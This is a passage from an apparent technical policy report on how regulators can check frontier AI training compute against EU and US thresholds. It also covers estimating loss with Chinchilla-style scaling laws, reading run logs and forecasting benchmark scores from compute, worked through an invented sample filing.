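The difference is even larger when a developer combines existing models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would count 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component model, which here is 10^25, because they doubt that joining the models adds much ability. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one.

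Differences in number format cause fewer problems. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and the 2023 US order also covered integer and floating-point operations. Erben and colleagues say that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so counting them equally loses little information.

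The EU has a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 5 × 10^25 operations for the sample model. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk. A company that added 3 × 10^25 operations to the sample model would therefore exceed the limit only if it could not determine or estimate the original compute. The one-third limit is also high for reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training.

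### How a true figure can mislead

A developer can follow the counting rules exactly and still report a figure that is a poor guide to the model's ability, for example after new reinforcement learning on an old base model. Suppose the developer of the sample model applies another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in 2027. A notice about the new run alone would give 3 × 10^25, while a cumulative count would rise by a fifth, to 1.8 × 10^26. An analyst could not detect a large gain in ability from either number. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI achieved such a gain when it turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1, probably with less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. An analyst therefore needs separate figures for the base model and the later training, with dates for both.

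Distillation can hide much more compute. Suppose the same developer uses the sample model to teach a student with 5 × 10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 operations, well below even the EU's threshold. The teacher must also process those tokens, at two operations per token for each of its 4 × 10^11 active parameters, which adds 8 × 10^24. Including the teacher's processing, as the Commission's general rule seems to require, brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. But this total still excludes the 1.5 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, so a regulator should expect filings to include such students.

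A developer can also split one effort into several runs below the threshold by starting a new project from the saved parameters of an earlier one. The Commerce Department's proposal might have allowed this. The European rule counts the training behind any reused parameters, but the regulator has to know about the reuse, which the run log can reveal. A model that starts from random parameters has a very high loss in its first steps, so a low loss at the start of the log suggests earlier training.

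### Compute spent on experiments

A filing about a final training run omits most of what a laboratory spends on developing models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

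These numbers are rough. The totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with projections for the end of the year. The documents spread $1 billion a year of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. If that is right, the sample run would be fairly small by OpenAI's standards of two years earlier.

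Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided better data by disclosing their research compute costs when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

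Newer figures from Anthropic are less detailed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least 66 per cent of this went to training, research and internal use. The filing does not separate final runs from experiments.

Experiments improve later models by showing developers what works. Two companies could therefore report the same compute for their final runs but produce models of different ability, because one had tried many more ideas first. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's, which may help explain how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 after a smaller final run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

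The experiments also make it hard to detect unreported runs. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range that Epoch AI uses, pre-training the sample model would cost between $144 million and $288 million. If that were a tenth of the developer's research compute budget, the whole budget would be roughly $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion. A regulator who compared the developer's chips with its reported runs would find most of the capacity unaccounted for. That would be normal for a developer that runs many experiments, but the unaccounted capacity would also be more than enough for another run of the same size.

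## Estimating the training loss from parameters, data volume and run logs

Once a regulator has checked a run's compute, it can estimate the model's loss from the parameter and token counts behind that figure. The calculation is short and uses public formulas, but for a run as large as the one in the sample filing, the formulas' errors are larger than the differences between competing models. A run log records the loss directly and is usually better evidence, though it is easy to misread.

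### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with a formula that most later research has used:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the runs they have.

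E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. If a is 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts this term by 21 per cent. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. More compute can shrink the last two terms but not E.

The loss is an average over tokens. Each token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it before seeing it. A loss of 1.8 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.8), or about one in six.

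Leaving out E makes long-range predictions much worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the five smallest models in Pythia, a public model family with eight sizes, and used them to predict the loss of the three largest. Without E, the prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 too low. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also lacks E, which helps explain why it predicts an 11 per cent lower loss for every tenfold increase in compute. For a run the size of the one in the sample filing, formulas with E predict that the same increase would lower the loss by only 1 or 2 per cent.

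### Two estimates for the sample filing

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the original constants. They did not have the underlying results, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot into a loss. Their constants differ noticeably from the published ones, as do the resulting loss estimates for the sample filing (N = 4 × 10^11, D = 5 × 10^13).

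| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| A/N^a for the sample filing | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| B/D^b for the sample filing | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Estimated loss | 1.80 | 1.88 |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to a programming choice. The original software averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the search for the best constants stop too early. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this. They had also rounded the constants they published. The unrounded values give the sample filing a loss of 1.792, about 0.09 below the replication's estimate.

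The replication's constants are the better choice. They match the recovered data more closely, and they imply an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their findings. The original constants imply a ratio of about 70. But the replication's standard error on E alone is 0.03, nearly half of the 0.065 that scale could still remove from the sample model's loss. On the original constants, scale could remove 0.106. The gap between the two estimates is about as large as the quantity a regulator wants to measure.

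A difference of 0.09 is large in practice. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would lower the sample model's estimated loss by only 0.02 to 0.03. On the original constants, a run with about a fiftieth of the sample run's compute would reach a loss of 1.88. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and about the same training compute, on a large range of tests, yet their estimated losses on the replication's constants differ by only 0.03 (1.97 and 2.00).

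Comparisons between runs are more reliable, because E cancels out. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The sample model's predicted loss is 0.023 below Llama's with the original constants and 0.011 below with the replication's. These estimates of the improvement differ by a factor of about two, but by only 0.012 in absolute terms. A regulator could therefore use the formula to compare the model in a filing with known models, even though the loss figure itself can't be trusted.

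That figure also would not match the developer's log, because it is the loss the sample model would have with 2022's methods, text and tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens). That tokeniser had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Newer tokenisers often have larger vocabularies, and their tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict, so an equally good model could show a considerably higher loss.

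### How far the fits can be stretched

The sample model has 25 times as many parameters as the largest model in the original experiments and processed 100 times as many tokens as the longest run. Its compute is therefore at least 2,500 times that of any run used in either fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that a change in training methods or data can alter the scaling curve.

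*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) was more reassuring about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper's parameter counts could be read in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2 per cent. The choice hardly affected the fitted constants, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying all of them by the same factor mostly changed A, which compensated for the error. Adding or subtracting a fixed number had a larger effect, moving E between 1.565 and 1.897. The largest of these additions was almost the size of the smallest model, so an accidental error would probably have a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the 20-to-1 rule when planning a run.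 But a regulator needs the loss itself, and the range they found for E is several times wider than the part of the sample model's loss that scale can remove.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs, including the replication's reconstructed data. For each set, they searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard method's answer, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest run. The estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Part of this difference arose because the standard method had not found the best constants, but a better search does not always remove it. On artificial data, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed 75-fold. The fiftyfold discrepancy in the sample filing is therefore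 not unusual.

Researchers have also questioned the formula's shape. *Skaling* (2026) let the parameter and data terms interact instead of adding them. On one public data set, this cut the error of the most distant predictions by about five-sixths when the fit used a limited selection of runs, but by only about 6 per cent when it used the full set.

The original formula also describes dense models. If the sample model is a mixture-of-experts model with 2 × 10^12 total parameters, entering that number instead of the number of active parameters lowers the replication's estimate from 1.88 to 1.86. The best value of N is probably between the two, because the additional parameters help but each token uses only some of them. The choice could matter more for Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token.

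Developers can estimate loss much more accurately with their own data. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, trained 88 models with a single recipe in a series called Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted several methods to the 81 smaller runs and tested them on the other seven, the largest of which used 10^23 operations, 333 times as many as any run in the fit. The standard formula missed the final loss by 0.149 on average, even though all the runs shared a recipe. The Marin team's own earlier forecast missed by only 0.018. Accurate forecasts this far beyond the fitted runs are therefore possible, but the conditions were favourable. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the recipe aims for the lowest loss on a given training budget and does not cover the long training of smaller models that many developers prefer.

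Marin also published a forecast before starting a run, predicting a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion active parameters. The model's actual loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Large companies make similar forecasts from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A regulator could ask for the forecast along with the notice of a planned run. If the finished model did far better than forecast, the regulator would have reason to ask what had changed.

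### What data volume adds

The sample filing gives 50 trillion tokens for 400 billion active parameters, or 125 tokens per parameter, about six times the 2022 optimum of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also care about running costs, which are lower for a smaller model trained for longer. Earlier models such as GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter.

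Training with more tokens per parameter than the optimum raises the loss only slightly. At 20 tokens per parameter, the sample run's 1.2 × 10^26 operations would train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The replication's constants give that model a loss of 1.878, against 1.882 for the smaller model in the filing. The smaller model needs 60 per cent fewer operations for each token it generates. A high ratio of tokens to parameters therefore suggests that the developer expects to run the model a great deal. If the developer has no plans to release it, the regulator might ask what it will be used for.

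Public data for such ratios comes only from much smaller models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) covers 130 experiments with up to 160 tokens per parameter. The largest model had 17 billion parameters.

The formula treats every token as new text, but good text is running short and developers often train on the same text more than once. Suppose the sample developer had 10 trillion different tokens and trained on them five times. The estimated loss would remain 1.882 if the repeats were as useful as new text, and would rise to 1.898, the figure for 10 trillion tokens, if they had no effect. The right estimate should lie between these values unless the repetition does harm.

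*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for estimating how much repeated and paraphrased text is worth. With constants fitted on models with 14 million and 30 million parameters, the formula predicted the losses of models with up to 600 million parameters and up to 64 passes through the data, with a typical error of about 8 per cent. That may be accurate enough for deciding whether to buy more data, but on a loss of 1.88 it is an error of 0.15, which is more than further scaling could remove from the sample model's loss.

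Filtering also changes how much a model learns from each token. Besiroglu and colleagues mention earlier research in which models trained on better data needed fewer tokens per parameter to reach the optimum. A developer that discards half its text as spam or near-duplicates may end up with a better model and a smaller token count. Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, can contain clear explanations and worked solutions that are scarce on the web, or only reworded versions of documents the model has already seen. The filing would show the same number of tokens in both cases.

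Even E depends on the text. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) fitted new constants for a different text collection and treated E as a property of that collection. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on program code from GitHub and 0.667 bits per byte on web text. A developer that adds more code to its training data can therefore report a lower loss without building a better model.

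For a regulator, the subjects covered by the data can matter more than the amount. Doubling the sample run's data to 100 trillion tokens would lower the estimated loss by less than 0.005. Removing a few billion tokens of virology would change the average loss even less, but could determine whether the model can help someone work with viruses. The 2023 order partly accounted for this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

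A useful filing would therefore break the token count down by source. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in a table that lists, for each of their six sources, its size, its share of training and the number of passes through it. Training made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but covered only 13 per cent of the code collection. A regulator would also want to know how much of the text was synthetic, which model generated that text and what the filters removed.

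### What a run log records

Training software adds an entry to the run log every step or every few steps. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, based on a batch of text that may contain millions of tokens. The main values in each entry are the loss, the learning rate (which controls how far the program moves the parameters at each step), the number of tokens so far and the time. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and often test them.

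The log can confirm other parts of the filing. If the sample run processed 100 million tokens per step, there should be 500,000 steps, and the timestamps should give an average of about 7.2 million tokens per second over the 80 days. Much higher speeds followed by long gaps would suggest that the developer had used the chips for something else during the gaps.

Engineers change many settings during a run, often for mundane reasons. In a public account of training a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin describes reducing the batch from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences so that it would divide evenly among the three groups of chips it had at the time. It went back to 8,192 after moving to other hardware. For roughly the first 70,000 steps, the loss jumped upward more often than it had in a smaller model the team had trained. Some outsiders told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the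 jumps were acceptable. A regulator should therefore be cautious about judging a model's quality from a bumpy loss curve.

After a hardware failure or a spike in the loss, engineers may restart training from an earlier checkpoint, so some steps appear twice in the log. The abandoned steps used chip time but did not contribute directly to the final model, so counting both versions would overstate the number of training tokens.

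A change in the data mix can suddenly lower the training loss for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Many developers switch to more carefully chosen text, with extra mathematics or code, towards the end of pre-training, and the loss falls at once if the new text is easier to predict. To separate this effect from learning, the regulator needs the validation loss, which is the loss on a fixed set of texts that the model never trains on. Validation loss is also more reliable when training data repeat, because a model can partly memorise text it has seen before.

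The checkpoint tests may be the most valuable entries in the run logs, because scores from several points in the run show directly what the model could do and how fast it was improving.

### Extrapolating a partial curve

The log of an unfinished run contains only the first part of the curve. The number of parameters is fixed, so only the data term in the formula still changes, and each doubling of the tokens shrinks it by the same proportion.

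Suppose the sample developer sends its log after training on 20 trillion of the planned 50 trillion tokens. The loss (invented, like the rest of the filing) was 1.950 after 5 trillion tokens, 1.930 after 10 trillion and 1.914 after 20 trillion. The first doubling lowered the loss by 0.020 and the second by 0.016, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further doubling lowers it by 0.8 times as much as the one before, the loss will be 1.901 after 40 trillion tokens and 1.898 after all 50 trillion. With unlimited data, it would level off at 1.850.

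Small errors in the logged loss affect long-range forecasts more. If the last reading had been 1.915 instead of 1.914, the forecast for the end of the run would rise by 0.003, to 1.901, while the estimated loss with unlimited data would rise by 0.020, to 1.870. A partial log is therefore much better for predicting the rest of the same run than for predicting a larger one.

The learning rate complicates this calculation. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of a run, which lets the parameters settle and lowers the loss further. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run that completed its learning-rate schedule on the same amount of text. In the example, the final loss would therefore probably be below 1.898. The regulator should ask for the planned schedule along with the log. If the developer stopped well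 before the schedule ended, the model is probably worse than one would estimate from its compute.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* takes such settings into account by predicting the end of a run from its first part, the compute, the data mix and the learning rate. Readers can remove the larger runs from the fit and see the predictions get worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* comes with public logs of about 2,000 training runs, which readers can use to practise on real curves.

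Other researchers predict test scores directly from the course of training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network receives a new model's scores from the first 20 per cent of its run, plus the probabilities that the model gave to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Over 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 percentage points. A conventional curve linking average loss to scores was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network's prediction ranges were also fairly well calibrated, as those meant to contain 80 per cent of the results contained 77.6 per cent.

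The individual probabilities evidently helped, since a version of the network given only averages did worse. Two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. A regulator using this method would have to ask developers to keep the probabilities, because normal logs contain only averages. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the method would work as well on a model more than 30 times larger.

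### Comparing losses between developers

Two developers' losses are not directly comparable, because they are averages over different tokens and usually over different texts. Suppose developer A reports a loss of 1.88 with tokens that average 4 bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter), while developer B reports 2.20 with tokens that average 5 bytes. Model A seems better. Converting the losses to bits per byte reverses the order:

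bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

Model A's loss is 1.88 ÷ (0.693 × 4) = 0.68 bits per byte, and model B's is 2.20 ÷ (0.693 × 5) = 0.63. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the loss into bits. Model B is better at predicting text even though its loss per token is higher, because each of its tokens covers more text. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing models with different tokens by combining the probabilities of word pieces into probabilities for whole words.

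The conversion does not help if the texts differ, so both developers need to measure the loss on a common collection. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with two other models this way, on 19 kinds of text from a public collection called the Pile. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind. Jurassic-1, a model from another developer, had a lower loss than Chinchilla on mathematics problems and technical chat logs but a higher loss on most of the others. A single average would have hidden these differences between kinds of text. A regulator could choose the kinds that concern it, such as virology papers or discussions of software flaws.

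A developer may have trained on a public collection of text, which would make the model look better than it is. New or secret text would avoid this. The regulator could send the developer a collection, or have an auditor test the model on it using the developer's machines. For 100 million tokens, the sample model would need 8 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of its pre-training compute. Few other measurements need so little compute, and this one would not require the developer to reveal its training data or the model's design.

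Loss-to-loss prediction can partly substitute for a common collection. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) compares models trained with the same compute on different data sets, including some made up entirely of code and others with none. It reports that subtracting a suitable constant from each model's loss makes one result proportional to a power of the other. Similar relationships hold between a model's training loss and its loss on other texts, and between two models' losses on those texts. In some settings, these relationships predicted losses more accurately than an ordinary scaling law for a single data set.

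A regulator could use such a relationship to translate one developer's losses into another's. It would need several pairs of runs to find the constants, but a filing about one large run supplies only a single point. The developer could provide the rest by training a few small models on its own data and on a public data set.

### What a log does not show

A pre-training log ends before most post-training begins, so it does not show what reinforcement learning adds. Reinforcement learning has its own curves, which record reward instead of loss.

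The average loss is also a poor measure of how well a model has learned rare subjects. If one token in 10,000 comes from texts on virology, and the model's loss on those texts falls from 3 to 2, the average falls by 0.0001. Normal variation from step to step would hide that change, although the model would have become much better at predicting these texts. A regulator concerned about virology needs the loss on those texts alone or, better still, tests of the finished model.

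Run logs may be incomplete, because developers write their own and could leave out a stage of training, a second run or an unwelcome test result. Checking the logged step counts and times against chip use would expose some omissions, but not a false loss curve, because altering the recorded loss doesn't change the number of steps or the chip use. An auditor could check the curve by remeasuring the loss of a few saved checkpoints.

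## From training loss to what the model can do

Analysts cannot tell from a loss of 1.88 alone whether a model can repair a program or answer a chemistry question. To estimate such abilities, they convert the loss into a test score, predict the score directly from compute, or look at the scores of many models from other developers that used similar amounts of compute. All three methods can work, but a developer can meet the conditions that make them accurate much more easily than a regulator can.

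### From compute to loss to score

The two-step method takes the estimated loss and adds a second curve, which links loss to the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Researchers often use an S-shaped curve, because scores level off near the bottom and the top of the scale:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (L − M)))

L is the loss, M is the loss at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets how steeply the score changes near M. Analysts fit k and M to models with known losses and scores.

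Suppose k is 10 and M is 1.90 (both invented, like the filing). A loss of 1.80 then gives a score of 73 per cent, and a loss of 1.88 gives 55 per cent. These are the loss estimates for the sample filing under two published sets of constants, so the choice of constants changes the predicted score by 18 percentage points.

Starting from a known model removes most of this gap. With the same two sets of constants, the sample model's predicted loss is 0.023 or 0.011 lower than that of Llama 3.1 405B. If Llama scored 60 per cent on the test, the curve would predict 65 or 63 per cent for the sample model. This comparison assumes that the sample developer got no more out of each operation than Meta did in 2024, which is unlikely for a model finished in late 2026.

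Developers can make the second step more accurate by measuring the loss on the test's correct answers instead of on general text. Meta did this for Llama 3, according to Krajewski and colleagues at Apple. In their own experiments, which used a single training recipe, even the loss on ordinary web text tracked most scores closely, and the fitted curves usually accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in scores between models. Most of the error comes from joining the two steps, because a small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger error in the predicted score where the second curve is steep.

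### Directly from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues therefore leave out the loss. Their formula has two constants for each test:

−ln(Q) = A ÷ C^a

Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and a are constants. The left side is zero for a perfect score and grows as the score falls. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the left side by the same proportion. Multiple-choice scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, which turns 25 per cent on a four-option test into 0.

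Suppose the sample developer trained two small models with the same recipe, and they scored 40 per cent with 10^23 operations and 55 per cent with 10^24. The left side of the formula falls from 0.916 to 0.598, which is 0.65 times its earlier value. The full pre-training run is 120 times larger than the second small run, and the formula gives it a score of 78 per cent. If the second small model had scored 53 per cent instead, the forecast would be 74 per cent, so a two-point error in that measurement would shift the forecast by four points.

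To test the formula, the Apple team fitted it to training runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The team trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, from the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Over twelve tests, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7 points.

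A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, covers other ratios of tokens to parameters. Its predictions were off by 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit, some of which had 160 tokens per parameter. The sample filing's ratio of 125 is within that range, but its pre-training run used about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the experiments.

### The GPT-4 forecasts and sudden abilities

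OpenAI published a forecast of this kind in 2023. It had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, and GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. For HumanEval, it extrapolated the mean log pass rate, which is the logarithm of the share of successful attempts at each problem, averaged over the problems. On this scale, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as going from 10 to 100 per cent, so small models can show progress long before they are useful for programming. OpenAI also noted that results on single problems were less regular than the average, and that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

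A forecast from small runs would be of little use if abilities appeared without warning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If its chance of success at each step is independent of the others, a steady improvement looks like this:

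| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |

When a model improves gradually at the single steps of a task, a researcher who records only finished tasks would see almost no progress and then a jump. Scoring may not explain every jump, though. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, and Krajewski and colleagues accept that both kinds of jump occur, those caused by scoring and those tied to a loss threshold.

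A jump that comes from how a task is scored can still matter to a regulator. An intruder who gets 19 of 20 steps right may still not get into the network, so the jump in the right-hand column is a real change in what someone can do with the model. A regulator who tracks the left-hand column can anticipate the jump.

### Multiple-choice questions and written answers

In 2024, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues asked why predicting the abilities of the largest models had "remained elusive", even on multiple-choice tests, which look like the easiest kind to forecast. One difficulty is that the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30 per cent and the most tempting wrong answer 25 per cent, so it gets the question right. After more training, these rise to 40 and 45 per cent. The loss on the correct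 answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, an analyst would have to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, which a loss figure does not include.

Tests in which the model writes its own solution avoid this problem and are closer to real work. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied such tests using the eight finished Pythia models and checkpoints saved during their training. They gave each one 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder set of competition mathematics, with many attempts at each problem. The score, pass-at-k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

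They then held out the largest run, which used about 2.2 × 10^22 operations, and predicted its result from runs that used less compute. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, that factor was closer to 30. Once the fit included models that close to the target, the error for one or 100 attempts settled at about 10 per cent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5 per cent, this error would give a forecast of 3.7 or 6.7 per cent.

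Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a different input, the probability a model assigns to a correct reference solution written in advance. The constants linking this probability to the pass rate barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with 1/100,000 of the target's compute, but the forecasts were no more accurate than those from compute. The formula also needs the target model's own reference probability, so it cannot replace compute in a forecast made before training. It suits a model that already exists but has not been tested thoroughly. An auditor with access to a checkpoint could measure the probability of a few hundred reference solutions in much less time than it takes to generate and mark thousands of attempts.

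### Fits across many developers' models

An outsider without a series of small runs can use models that other developers have published, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Instead of training their own models, researchers collect existing ones from different sources, estimate the compute used to train each and relate it to the test scores. A few underlying factors often account for most of the differences in scores across many tests, so a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others.

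The largest recent study of this kind is by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, with more than 2,000 models that they tested themselves. Nearly all were fine-tuned versions of open-weight models. Instead of the average score at a given compute, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models stay below:

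attainable score = y + H ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × log10 C)))

This is the S-shaped curve again, with pre-training compute C in place of the loss. The constants y and H set the curve's bottom and height, and a and b set its position and steepness.

Zhang and colleagues avoided using the best score at each level because a single odd model can determine it. One fine-tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, published as "Benchmaxx", scored 48 per cent on the hardest competition mathematics problems, while the next best version scored 8 per cent. The researchers did not investigate why, but training on the test questions would produce such a result.

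For 10^24 operations, the curves give these attainable scores:

| Test | What it covers | Attainable score (per cent) | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83 | Less well in the earliest comparison |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition mathematics problems | 54 | No |
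| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54 | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42 | Yes |

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. "Yes" means that the share of later models below the curve was within two points of the intended 98 per cent. This standard is loose, because at 96 per cent twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. Taking compute into account reduced the average calibration error only from 3.6 points, with a single number that ignored compute, to 2.2 points, with the S-shaped curve.

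Such a curve can quickly go out of date, as it has in mathematics. A related fit estimated that a 13-billion-parameter model could score 3 per cent on MATH Level 5 if it were among the earliest models in the data, and 94 per cent if it were among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, the estimates were 15 and 52 per cent. Better training has enabled small models to solve hard mathematics problems, but knowledge still seems to need a large model. Similarly, among leading closed models, scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not.

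These curves may not hold at the sample filing's 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only within the range of compute that both periods shared, and the most widely used base models on the leaderboard had at most 72 billion parameters. The curves also describe only what the developers of open-weight models and their users have achieved. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true limit could be higher if some group of developers that is rare in the data consistently does better, and leading companies that keep their models to themselves are such a group.

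For models inside the range, though, a regulator can maintain the curves without any developer's help. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about a fifth of the testing by choosing models spread across the range of compute. The regulator would need to repeat the testing often and use tests on which the best models can still improve. On an older version of the leaderboard, extra compute had almost stopped raising the attainable score on five of the six tests, either because the tests had become too easy or because models had trained on the questions.

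### Why some forecasts succeed and others fail

Researchers disagree sharply about whether anyone can forecast test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho published *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* in 2025, and Krajewski and colleagues challenged that view the same year. Much of the disagreement depends on which models researchers base a forecast on and which models' scores they try to predict.

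Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, provide a direct comparison between predictions for models in the same family and for models from other developers. They fitted a formula to the arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation scores of versions of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then predicted the scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and of four models from other developers. Errors across the three tasks averaged 1.9 points for the larger Llama and 6.8 points for the other developers' models, even though three of those four were closer in compute to the fitted models than the larger Llama was. The largest error was for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which scored 26 points higher on common-sense reasoning than predicted.

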